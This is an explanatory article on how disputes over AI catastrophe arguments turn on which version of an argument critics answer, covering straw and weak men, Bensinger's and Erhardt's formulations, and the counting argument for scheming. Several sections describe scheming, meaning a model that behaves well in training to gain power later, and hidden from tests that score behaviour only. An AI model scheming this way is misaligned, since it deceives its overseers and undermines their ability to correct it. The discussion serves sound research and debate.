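# Disputes over whether critics of AI alignment arguments engage their strongest version

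## What it means to attack the wrong version of an argument

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Some researchers argue that the problem is so hard, and future systems will be so capable, that failure could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. When critics dispute these arguments, defenders often reply that the critics have refuted only a weak version and left the strong one unanswered. Critics often respond that defenders produced the strong version only after the weak one had been refuted. A version of an argument is one specific set of premises and a conclusion, among several that go by the same name.

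In an invented example, Ruth, a critic, publishes a reply to an article by Daniel, who thinks advanced AI is dangerous. She writes that his case rests on a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet they came to want other things and invented contraception. Similarly, training selects an AI system for being helpful, so the system will probably come to want something else. Ruth objects that AI developers constantly observe and correct a system's behaviour, and that nothing like this happened in evolution. She concludes that the comparison fails, and that the case for worry fails with it.

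Daniel answers, "That is not my argument." He did give the comparison with evolution as a reason in one paragraph of his article, but he spent most of it arguing that training checks only behaviour, and that systems with quite different goals can behave alike while someone is checking. Ruth replies with a link to a popular talk in which Daniel's colleague Ada argues only from evolution.

Several of the real disputes depend on Daniel's point about behaviour. A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculations, and billions of adjustable numbers determine what it does. In training, developers give the model tasks and score its outputs, and an algorithm shifts each number slightly in whichever direction would have raised the score. After many rounds, the model scores well. Training in effect selects by behaviour among all the models the numbers could describe. Two models that produce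 the same outputs on the training tasks get the same score, whatever goes on inside them.

Suppose that several models all learn to write good computer code. One has the goal of giving users programs that work. Another has the goal of getting high scores. A third has a goal unrelated to code, and writes good code because it has worked out that this will get it released and trusted, after which it could pursue that goal freely. This last model is scheming, which means it behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals. A model could scheme only if it had a goal that extended beyond its current task, some understanding that it was in training, and the ability to plan. If all the models behave equally well, the scores don't show which one is scheming. Much of the dispute is about how likely a schemer is compared with a model that simply has the goal its developers wanted.

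### Straw men, weak men, hollow men and steelmen

A straw man is a distorted version of someone's position, refuted as if they held it. Walton (1996), in *The straw man fallacy*, adopts a three-part account from the textbook writers Johnson and Blair: the critic attributes a position to someone, that person actually holds a different one, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though it were the real one. A misquotation therefore counts as a straw man only if the critic uses it in a refutation. Aikin and Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives a mild example in which one philosopher reports that many people want to amend their association's expensive and stressful job interview system, and another replies that abandoning it completely would be a bad idea.

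Cases are harder to judge when the speaker leaves a premise unstated. Daniel's paragraph on evolution needs a premise that connects evolution with training, but he never wrote one. Ruth supplied a strict one, under which any important difference between the two defeats the comparison. Daniel may have meant only that selection for one thing has been known to produce creatures that want another. Walton says a critic commits a variant of the straw man by holding an argument from analogy, which tolerates exceptions, to the standard of a deductive proof. Still, Ruth did not misquote Daniel, and his argument needs some premise to fill the gap.

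Talisse and Aikin's *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006) proposed a second form of the fallacy, which can occur without distorting anyone's words. Ribeiro's *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises this form as misrepresenting the state of a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. The critic refutes a "weak man", a version of the argument that some people do hold but that is not the best available, as if it were the best. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, a supporter of local food gives three independent reasons for it: it uses less petroleum-based fertiliser, needs less transport and supports local farms. Her critic argues that the fuel savings from transport are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. Even if he is right about the fuel, he has not answered her other two reasons.

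Ruth's reply is a straw man, though it is close to being a weak man. She wrote that Daniel's case "rests on" the comparison with evolution, which misdescribes his article because it mostly argues something else. If she had called the comparison one of his reasons, refuted it and then dismissed his whole case, she would have described him accurately, and her reply would have been a weak man.

A hollow man is a version of an argument that nobody holds, which the critic invents and attributes to a vague opponent, often with the words "some say". Someone on a large internet forum has defended nearly every position, so a critic accused of this can usually find one anonymous comment that turns her hollow man into a weak man. Walton quotes a worse case from the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another premise from other members,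 draws the conclusion, and attributes it to the whole party. Every member may deny that conclusion, some because they reject the first premise and the rest because they reject the second. Walton classes this as a straw man, but it could equally be called a hollow man, because nobody holds the whole argument even though some members hold each premise.

A steelman, by contrast, is a version of an argument that someone other than its holder, usually the critic, has made stronger. Aikin and Casey call it an "iron man": one speaker offers something hard to defend, and another replaces it with something more defensible, often for the benefit of an audience. A textbook by Vernon and Nissen, which Walton quotes with approval, gives a good reason to do this, which is that nobody can argue effectively against a doctrine with a large following unless they can state it in its strongest form.

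*Don't Feed The Trolls* gives an example of how replacing someone's argument with a stronger one can go wrong. In a 2012 television interview, Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the US House of Representatives, how his party's refusal ever to raise taxes was consistent with Ronald Reagan having raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's years in office than before. That claim is better, but it was not the one at issue, and by crediting it to Cantor, the blogger made Stahl's accurate question look like a mistake.

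Aikin and Casey use such cases to identify four rough signs that improving an argument does harm: the repaired argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed anyway, the repair takes time that clearer issues need, it encourages more bad arguments from the same speaker, or it makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man. The last sign matters most for Ruth. If a friend of Ada's added Daniel's point about behaviour to Ada's talk and then accused Ruth of missing it, he would be treating her as the blogger treated Stahl.

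### Reading charitably and rewriting

The usual safeguard against straw men is the principle of charity. Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, states it as a requirement to read an argument as giving stronger rather than weaker reasons, even against one's first impression, when the wording and background make that reading plausible. The plausibility condition matters most. Suppose Daniel wrote in one sentence that an AI "will" come to want something else, but wrote "will probably" in the sentences around it. It would be charitable for Ruth to read the odd sentence as "will probably" too, and she could point to the surrounding sentences to justify that reading. Supplying the premise that companies will release their systems too early would also help Daniel, but if nothing in his article suggests it, Ruth would be changing his argument rather than interpreting it.

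Some cases fall in between. In a classroom scene from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, a student objects to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for society if they did not know their own place in it. The student asks how people could choose if they know nothing about themselves. The professor praises him for seeing that social relations make people who they are. The student probably saw no such thing, so the professor's reply is a stretch as a report of his argument, though it may work very well as teaching.

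Govier's *A New Approach to Charity* describes the risk behind such cases, which is that an interpreter who looks for what is sensible may attribute her own views to other people. Defenders of the principle of charity answer that it need not go that far. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* raises a different difficulty. An argument of this kind has at least two parties, and generosity to one easily becomes unfairness to the other, as in Stahl's case.

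Walton thinks a speaker can settle the matter, up to a point, by saying what he meant. A speaker who is present has special authority over what his position is now, but he is still bound by his earlier words on what it was then. If Daniel says "That is not my argument," Ruth can take his word for what he argues today, but the two of them have to go back to the article to establish what he argued there. (A speaker who retreats to a modest claim under challenge and later returns to the bold one commits a separate fault, called the motte-and-bailey.) If the speaker is absent, Walton wants evaluators to keep strictly to the text and give the speaker the benefit of the doubt where it allows competing readings.

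### When two statements are the same argument

Rereading the text does not settle the dispute between Ruth and Daniel, because they may agree on every word of it and still disagree about what "the argument" is. Logicians have proposed several ways to count arguments.

Irving Copi's logic textbook counts arguments by their conclusions, so all the premises supporting one conclusion belong to one argument. Ruth, Ada and Daniel are discussing the conclusion that an AI trained to be helpful will probably come to want something else. On Copi's count, there is one argument with two supports, Ruth has removed one of them, and Daniel is wrong to say that the argument was not his. *A Few Remarks On The Individuation Of Arguments* (1998) objects that this treats plainly different arguments as one. Anselm's proof of God's existence and Aquinas's Third Way share a conclusion. If Anselm's proof is bad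 and Aquinas's is good, no grade fits the supposed single argument. Calling it bad ignores Aquinas's success, calling it good ignores Anselm's failure, and calling it middling ignores that someone has proved the conclusion.

*Arguments as Abstract Objects* (Simard Smith and Moldovan 2011) starts from Mark Vorobej's rule that two people offer the same argument only if they infer the same conclusion from the same premises. Under this rule, Daniel is right that Ruth refuted a different argument, because his premises include the point about behaviour and her reconstruction does not. But a defender who adds a premise after each objection would also have a new argument each time, and could truthfully say that every refutation was of a different argument. Simard Smith and Moldovan liken arguments to chess or a piece of music, which people create and which have a history. Chess is still chess after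 its rules change, but an argument that consists of an exact set of propositions cannot lose one and remain the same argument.

*A Few Remarks On The Individuation Of Arguments* proposes counting arguments by their inferences, the separate steps from premises to a conclusion. By that count, Daniel's article contains two arguments, one from evolution and one from behaviour. Ruth refuted the first but did not address the second, so Daniel should have replied, "That is not my only argument." But she may not have refuted even the first. Under Vorobej's rule, two people are discussing the same argument only if they also agree on how the conclusion is meant to follow from the premises. If Daniel offered the evolution comparison as loose evidence and Ruth attacked it as a proof, she missed that argument too.

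These tests don't depend on who holds the argument. Simard Smith and Moldovan deliberately leave the arguer out, since people can mention or consider an argument without putting it forward. In public disputes, though, people often use "the argument" of a party or a movement to mean whatever its members say. By that test, Ruth has refuted Ada's argument, and Daniel is complaining on behalf of someone Ruth wasn't arguing against. Whether Ruth has also refuted "the AI risk argument" depends on how many people argue as Ada does. Walton warns that such group positions are the difficult ones, because there is no single speaker to quote and the critic has to extrapolate from what people with roughly that view usually say.

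*A Few Remarks* concedes that the looser ways of counting arguments do no harm in ordinary talk. They can do harm when someone claims to have refuted an argument, because Ruth can count arguments by their conclusions while Daniel counts them by their premises, and both can be right.

### When a weak version deserves an answer

Ruth can separately argue that Ada's talk is the version people know. The forum post *What are the limits of the weak man* quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who observes that the best arguments for Christianity may be those of Aquinas or Augustine, but few believers believe because they read them, and that simple arguments spread more easily than sophisticated ones. The post therefore ranks arguments by how defensible they are and by how representative they are of the people who share the conclusion. Ada's talk may be highly representative even if it is not very defensible.

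Ruth has another reason to refute Ada's talk if a minister cites it to defend a new law. Her refutation would be a public service, even though Daniel's reasons might still justify the law.

Definitions of a weak man differ on this point. In his blog post *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), Scott Alexander reserves the term for terrible arguments that only a few unrepresentative people hold, so a popular argument doesn't count, however bad it is. For Aikin and Casey, a bad popular argument does count once a critic refutes it and draws conclusions from that about the whole opposing case. Two people can therefore agree about everything Ruth did and still disagree about whether she weak-manned anybody.

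*What are the limits of the weak man* goes further and treats it as a warning sign when a careful minority keeps having to produce better arguments for something the majority believes for bad reasons. It argues that the minority must then explain how the majority came to be right by accident. This is too strong as a general rule, and an example in the post counts against it. Many people accept evolution while thinking that single organisms evolve during their lifetimes. Biologists constantly correct them, and that is not evidence against evolution. The difference is probably that Darwin made his case before the popular misunderstanding arose. When someone assembles a case after the conclusion already has a following, it is fair to ask how those followers came to be right.

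Refuting a weak version of an argument misleads readers when they infer that no better version exists. Readers normally assume that a critic who answers one argument has picked the one that matters. *Don't Feed The Trolls* says the fault lies in using the refutation to end a discussion early and to portray opponents as not worth hearing. It contrasts this with a conversation about arguments against gay marriage, in which one speaker mentions a blogger who said that allowing it would leave nothing to stop him from marrying his box turtle. She commits no fallacy, because she claims nothing about the other arguments.

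Alexander worries that the damage happens even without such a claim. People who have often watched atheists refute creationism may feel that no other argument for religion needs an answer, so a believer who rejects creationism has cause to feel threatened too. *Weak Men Are Superweapons* opens with a small example of this reaction. One Tumblr user attacks people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism, and another, who had diagnosed herself after careful research, responds as if the attack were aimed at her.

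Newcomers are poorly placed to notice when an argument has been misrepresented. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that detecting a misrepresentation requires knowing what the correct representation would be, and a reader who first meets Daniel's views in Ruth's reply doesn't know that. Ruth could have avoided misleading that reader by adding one sentence to say that she was answering the popular version and that Daniel's article also contained another argument, which she had not answered.

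## Arguments for AI catastrophe that have no single agreed text

Unlike Ruth, who could check Daniel's article to see what he had argued, critics of the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe often have no agreed text to consult. In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. A canonical source is a text that the people who hold an argument accept as the version critics should answer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do, and "ruin" here means that it kills everyone.

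Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the source of many of the disputed arguments. *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (Erhardt, 2023) reports that he replied to Chalmers by pointing to lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers complained that he saw plenty of considerations but "no clear central chain of reasoning", and he eventually suggested a formulation himself. Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers wanted to know how the considerations fitted together and Yudkowsky answered by listing them.

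An argument with explicit premises and steps is practical because a reader who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false or which step fails. If the case is instead a list of forty considerations, a reader can reject half of them and still not know whether the conclusion holds. In May 2023, two people tried to write the explicit argument Chalmers had asked for.

### Bensinger's five premises

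Rob Bensinger, then on MIRI's staff, published the first attempt. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, writes about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. He counts a system as early if someone builds it within five years of the moment when a developer first realises, correctly, that it could have one working within a year. His premises, shortened, are these:

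1. Without a breakthrough in alignment, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake will, as a strong default, want to kill all humans if it can.
2. Without a breakthrough in alignment, such systems will, as a strong default, not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without a breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination, developers will, as a strong default, scale early systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
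4. If it is very likely that neither breakthrough will come in time, then, given the three defaults above, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
5. It is very likely that neither breakthrough will come in time.

The conclusion that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone does follow from the premises. The fourth premise joins the others, and Bensinger anticipates that a critic could grant three strong defaults but deny that they are strong enough together. Suppose "very likely" means at least 90 percent, and each default has a 90 percent chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then only 73 percent. To reach 90 percent together, each would need about 97 percent. Bensinger says he could respond by switching to a probabilistic argument, or by stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough to make the fourth premise true. That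 stipulation would make the three defaults harder to establish.

He also admits that the fifth premise claims more than the conclusion needs. Everyone could still die if alignment researchers made a real breakthrough that fell short of solving the problem. A critic who pointed to such a breakthrough would refute the premise as written but do little to weaken the case for worry.

Chalmers had also asked for canonical sources for individual premises, but few existed. Bensinger knew of no good text that fully captured MIRI's thinking on why these systems would pursue goals. MIRI had never written a canonical case for expecting them to be very powerful, or a centralised one for expecting no breakthroughs. Bensinger posted his version without waiting for colleagues to approve it, and warned that Yudkowsky and others might not endorse it. He also directed readers to premise-by-premise statements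 by Joe Carlsmith and Katja Grace. Anyone who refuted Bensinger's five premises in 2023 would therefore have had to argue separately that the refutation also applied to Yudkowsky's position.

### Erhardt's version

Five days later, Erhardt published an argument in sixteen numbered steps, a style that analytic philosophers prefer. It uses a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much an agent prefers it. In the opening steps, Erhardt argues that alignment matters because a powerful AI will move the world a long way towards whatever its utility function scores highly. If alignment fails, that function is hostile to human values, so the world will move towards something hostile to them too.

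Erhardt's main argument then tries to show that failure is the default:

- Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values.
- If most are hostile, an unreliable process for picking one will most likely pick a hostile one.
- Developers will give AI systems their utility functions by gradient descent, the usual training algorithm.
- Gradient descent is an unreliable way to give an agent a utility function.
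- Therefore, AI systems will most likely end up with hostile ones.

The remaining steps support two of these premises. Erhardt argues that most functions are hostile because satisfying any of them uses up limited resources, which are then unavailable for satisfying the others. To argue that gradient descent is unreliable, he uses the comparison with evolution that Ruth attacked, and describes the goals humans ended up with as proxies for genetic fitness. He warns that some of the steps are not deductively valid and says he can think of further support for both premises.

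The two versions argue in the same general direction but differ in almost everything else. Erhardt has no premise about timing, breakthroughs or coordination, and he never mentions killing. Bensinger doesn't mention utility functions in his five premises. He says a system has "goals" in his sense if it steers towards outcomes at all, even if it has several goals that conflict or change. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions the step from goal-directed behaviour to maximising a utility function, an objection that applies to Erhardt's wording but not to Bensinger's.

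None of Bensinger's premises states that most possible utility functions are hostile. In support of his first premise, he does argue that a system will usually benefit from more power and resources, whatever state of the world it is steering towards, and that most goals that don't specifically include human welfare will favour killing humans if there is an easy and reliable way to do it. But this argument is about what a system will do once it has a goal, whereas Erhardt counts possible goals to predict which one a system will have.

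### An objection that defeats only one of them

Gyges, in *Counting arguments and AI*, objects that reasoning from the number of possibilities would also rule out phone autocorrect. Any mistyped word has a great many possible corrections, yet autocorrect does far better than chance because it doesn't search through all of them.

Erhardt's second premise has this weakness. If 990 of 1,000 possible utility functions are hostile, a process that draws one at random will pick a hostile one 99 percent of the time. But a training process that leans towards the functions its developers want might produce a hostile one 30 percent of the time. That process is far too unreliable to trust with a powerful AI, but it most likely produces a friendly function, so the premise is false.

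Erhardt could repair it by defining "unreliable" as no better than a random draw. But then the comparison with evolution would work only if natural selection had given humans their goals at random, and it didn't. Erhardt calls those goals proxies, and a proxy for genetic fitness, such as wanting sex or caring for one's children, is closely connected with it.

The same objection removes one of Bensinger's reasons for his second premise but does not refute it. He cites the huge variety of possible minds as a reason to think that an AI nobody had tried to align would not share human values. But he has other reasons to doubt that developers can make a system value human survival. Human values have many parts, and leaving out one can ruin the result. A system that optimises hard for an approximate target also magnifies small differences between the target and what people really wanted. To refute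 the premise, a critic would have to show that training does make systems value human survival. The 30 percent figure above is invented, but if someone established a similar figure for real systems, Bensinger's premise would be false too.

Other objections count against Bensinger's argument but not Erhardt's. One reader commented on Bensinger's post that an AI indifferent to humans would want to kill them only if it was confident of replacing all the human work that keeps it running. This challenges Bensinger's conclusion that everyone dies. Erhardt's conclusion is unaffected, because an AI could have a hostile utility function and still keep people alive to run the power stations. Bensinger can reply that he only said such a system would kill humans if it could do so reliably and with little loss to itself, which an AI that depends on human labour can't. His case then depends more heavily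 on early systems quickly outgrowing that dependence. Other commenters disputed that they would, arguing that new technology takes experiments as well as thought.

Even the explicit version was ambiguous. A commenter asked whether "par-human" reasoning meant the level of one person or of all humanity, and if one person, which person. Bensinger gave two details that his posted definition lacked. He suggested the top 5 percent of Americans with doctorates in science or engineering, and said he wanted the definition to include running experiments and using physical tools.

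### One chain or many reasons

Bensinger called his argument "artificially structured" because he didn't think it was why anyone expected catastrophe. He wrote that the real reason was "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and that the evidence that mattered most would differ from person to person and might be hard to identify. This is a cumulative case, in which many separate considerations support a conclusion but none proves it alone. The five premises were meant to organise discussion by letting people say which one they doubted. Bensinger affirms all five, so they aren't a hollow man. But he didn't reach his view through them, so refuting one might show that he was wrong about something without changing his mind much.

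Yudkowsky had already objected to people looking for a central argument in what he said. In September 2021 he discussed the difficulty of alignment over chat with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, and MIRI published the transcript. After early attempts to summarise it went wrong, Yudkowsky added a note at the top asking readers not to report anything in it as his "main" idea, his "key point" or his "primary" argument. He asked them to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", and to describe a "main scenario" as a hypothetical he had sketched in a conversation in September 2021. He explained that people get stuck on different points, so what he says changes drastically with the listener. He also said that the recommended wording reports what a reader observed, whereas "main" is a guess, often a wrong one, about what he is thinking.

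One of the summaries came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who wrote it for a newsletter and sent a draft to Yudkowsky and Ngo to check. The draft began by setting out Yudkowsky's "main argument" in four steps. Yudkowsky said by email that these were answers he had customised for Ngo's questions, and that he would accept "his argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo" as the description instead. Shah agreed but asked what role the argument played in Yudkowsky's overall view. It might be one of several fairly independent arguments, in which case refuting it would make almost no difference to that view, or it might be his main argument with some emphases added for Ngo, in which case refuting it would make a big difference. Shah also allowed that it might be something Yudkowsky rarely thought about that had happened to come up.

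The dialogue shows why the request was reasonable. Ngo was hopeful partly because AI systems might do most of the alignment research. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to do this would already be dangerous. Someone who assumes that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind needs a different answer, which is that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Yudkowsky says that in earlier years he mostly had to explain points like that one, and that superintelligence is possible at all. If a newspaper reported his reply to Ngo as the core of his position, readers who had never thought of handing alignment research to AI would get an answer to a question they hadn't asked. Critics would then refute that answer and believe they had refuted his whole position. In the terms of the previous section, they would have refuted a weak man because the reply had been described as "main".

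But a critic can fairly ask what she should do instead. If no argument is the main one, a defender can answer any refutation by saying that his view rests on something else. *Varieties of doom*, a forum essay, describes the feared outcomes as interlocking layers and says that discussion rarely changes minds in large part because someone who stops believing in one outcome simply moves the anxiety to another. In *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that merely having many arguments is no merit. That is surely right about the number by itself, since a community that spends twenty years looking for reasons to expect catastrophe will find many whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The number is informative only when compared with how many reasons an equally determined search on the other side would have found.

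Critics build cumulative cases too. The AI Impacts post lists gaps and counterarguments, and its author concedes that someone may already have filled a given gap in writings the author hasn't read. A defender who fills one gap hasn't refuted the list, and could make the same complaint about it that critics make about Yudkowsky.

### What would count against a cumulative case

A cumulative case can still be checked. Doctors came to believe that smoking causes lung cancer because of patient surveys, long-term follow-up studies, animal experiments and the chemistry of tar, none of which was conclusive alone. But if people who gave up smoking had developed lung cancer as often as those who continued, the whole case would have been seriously weakened.

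Refuting part of a cumulative case should also lower confidence in the conclusion, even if only slightly. Suppose someone puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 10, then encounters ten independent considerations that each multiply the odds by 1.5. Her odds rise to nearly 6 to 1, a probability of about 85 percent. If a critic shows that one of the ten is worthless, she should drop to 79 percent, and she can truthfully say that it made little difference. If the critic refutes five, she should drop to about 43 percent. If she still says 85 percent after losing five, she no longer has a cumulative case, even if she calls it one. Shah's question to Yudkowsky is therefore the right one to ask, ideally before debating any particular point.

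The arithmetic assumes that the considerations are independent, which critics can dispute. Erhardt uses natural selection to argue that gradient descent is unreliable, while Bensinger uses it to argue that a search for problem-solving ability tends to produce systems with goals. If training turned out to be very unlike natural selection, both arguments would lose support.

It also matters how the considerations fit together. The writer Richard Hanania argues in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* that the structure favours sceptics, because they need to be right about only one argument, no matter which. Yudkowsky told Ngo almost the opposite, that eliminating five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Each is right about a different part of the case. Bensinger's conclusion needs all five of his premises, so a sceptic has to defeat only one. But several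 reasons support each premise, and refuting one of them is not enough to defeat it.

*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* objects, much like Chalmers, that nobody tried to organise Yudkowsky's 2022 post *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* into a single logical argument. Bensinger later did much of this by grouping 26 of the post's numbered points under one claim, that developers won't be able to give the first STEM-level systems goals good enough for safety. Refuting one of those points achieves little, but a critic who shows that developers can give the systems such goals has refuted a claim the conclusion needs, and doesn't have to address the points individually.

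Anyone making a cumulative case must also let evidence count in both directions. Bensinger quotes a warning that people who take comfort from language models doing well on moral dilemmas have misunderstood the problem, because weaker systems will score better and better on measures of alignment and create a false sense of security. The warning may be right, but the rules of probability limit how far anyone can discount good behaviour. A person's present confidence has to equal the average of what it would be after each possible observation, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she is 60 percent confident of catastrophe, thinks today's models are as likely to misbehave as not, and would rise to 70 percent if they did. Then she has to fall to 50 percent if they don't. She can treat good behaviour as almost no evidence only if she was nearly certain of seeing it, and in that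 case she can't claim afterwards that she expected misbehaviour. Likewise, a sceptic who finds good behaviour reassuring has to become more worried when a model behaves badly.

These checks are much easier when someone writes the considerations down. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists ten arguments, with counterarguments and the names of people who have discussed each one favourably. For the argument that competent AI agents will have goals at odds with human welfare, it names Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. It also notes that the argument seems to apply to corporations, so its supporters need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. A critic who raises this objection knows whose case it weakens, though their grounds differ.

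MIRI eventually published an authorised text as well, *The Problem* (2024), which it presents as a thorough account of its position. The repost on the forum LessWrong (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists Yudkowsky among the authors. The text's five key points are that AI won't stop at human-level ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, that building such a system would be lethally dangerous, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

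In 2023, Bensinger argued that early AGI would very likely kill everyone, partly because governments were very unlikely to achieve a breakthrough in coordination. MIRI's later text, *The Problem*, instead argues that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. A critic who proved that governments would stop them would refute the 2023 argument but not *The Problem*, which recommends that governments do so. Later in 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu still complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there was "no standard argument to respond to".

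## The counting argument for scheming and its versions

Erhardt's step from "most possible utility functions are hostile" to "training will most likely produce a hostile one" is a counting argument, which infers what training will probably produce from how many possibilities of each kind exist. The best-known counting argument is about scheming. A schemer behaves well in training whatever it ultimately wants, so a huge variety of goals could make a model a schemer, while only a few could make it behave well for honest reasons. Since training selects by behaviour, the argument goes, it will probably produce a schemer.

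Whether the counting argument's conclusion follows depends on what one counts. Counting goals, tables of answers, a network's parameter settings or computer programs gives different totals, and the differences are large enough to reverse the conclusion.

### The strict and hazy versions

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. He sorts the models that would score highly into four classes. A "training saint" wants gold coins in the episode. A reward seeker wants the reward itself. A model with a misgeneralised goal wants something that accompanied gold coins throughout training, such as round gold objects. A schemer wants something beyond the episode, and collects coins because doing well now should bring it power later.

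His strict counting argument, shortened, has four steps:

1. The non-schemers need fairly specific goals in order to score highly.
2. A schemer can score highly with a very wide range of goals, such as having as many paperclips, staples or happy people as possible over all time.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably select a schemer.

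Step 2 holds only if scheming is a good way to pursue those goals, and Carlsmith is unsure that it is. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts to scheme. Any other long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour, so the model's goal could drift without lowering its reward, and then scheming would not have protected the original goal. More power would also do little to advance some goals. A model whose goal is to have at least one paperclip, and which can make a dozen now, has little reason to wait for a takeover that may never come. So fewer goals lead to scheming than extend beyond the episode, though there could still be very many.

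The larger problem is that step 4 follows only if training is about equally likely to select each individual high-scoring model, and none of the earlier steps supports that. Carlsmith compares this inference to guessing where Bob went to dinner. Bob's area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide. Training may similarly favour a whole class of models.

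Counting also doesn't account for how strongly a process selects, a weakness that the autocorrect example exposed in Erhardt's argument. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer goals for every other goal, which makes a schemer all but certain if training picks at random. But if each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and he thinks a large training run may have over a million. He made up the ratio, and the calculation doesn't show that training would select against schemers. That would happen only if being a schemer reduced the model's reward or the training method disfavoured schemers for another reason.

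Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. If scheming is a good strategy, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score highly. So unless someone has a strong account of why training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters in this version. A model could also play along in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that much weight because it is only one odd goal.

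He rightly calls this argument "unprincipled and informal", but its conclusion is also much weaker than the strict version's. "Substantial weight" could mean 5 percent or 50 percent, and the argument gives no way to choose between them. It is a fair reason to investigate scheming, but it can't support the strict version's conclusion that training will *probably* produce a schemer.

### Counting functions

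In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To generalise, a network has to learn a fairly specific function (a complete table that pairs every possible input with an output). An overfitting network can give almost any output on new inputs, so there are more overfitting functions than generalising ones. By the parody's reasoning, training should therefore produce a network that overfits. Real networks generalise well, so Belrose and Pope conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning.

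They illustrate this with a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of possible functions from pairs to sums is therefore 19,999 to the power of 100 million, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. A function that gets all 992 right can still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 pairs.

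If training picked one of these functions at random, the function would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, so it would answer about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million correctly. The chance of it getting more than half right would be roughly 1 in a number with 185 million digits. But the real network learned to add numbers it had never seen.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Networks therefore generalise because ordinary training avoids these functions, not because they can't represent them. The experimenters rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. They also lay close to the networks that ordinary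 training finds, one of which scored 98.5 percent on new examples.

This is a decisive objection to giving every function equal weight. (Some defenders of the counting argument denied that they had done this, which is a separate dispute.) But it doesn't show that schemers are rare, because a schemer is not an overfitter. A schemer that learned to add would also get new addition problems right, since it wants to look good. Testing a network on new examples reveals overfitting but might not reveal scheming, so good results on those tests can't distinguish schemers from honest models.

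Belrose and Pope apply the same parody to the hazy version. In the parody, there are lots of ways to overfit, so without an explanation of why training won't produce an overfitter, overfitting deserves substantial weight. The parody is less damaging here, because many researchers before deep learning expected networks with more parameters than training examples to overfit. That expectation was reasonable until experiments refuted it. The hazy argument explicitly allows evidence to overrule it in this way, but test scores alone can't do so in the case of scheming.

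### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The rule works for dice, but they point out that people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. It fails when applied to every angle at which a die could come to rest, because dice almost never balance on a corner. It can also give any event a probability of one half, on the grounds that the event either happens or doesn't.

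Bertrand's paradox, which they mention in a note, shows how deep the problem goes. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable ways to choose it:

- Choose the two endpoints at random. If one endpoint is at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side only when the other falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
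- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side when the midpoint lies inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

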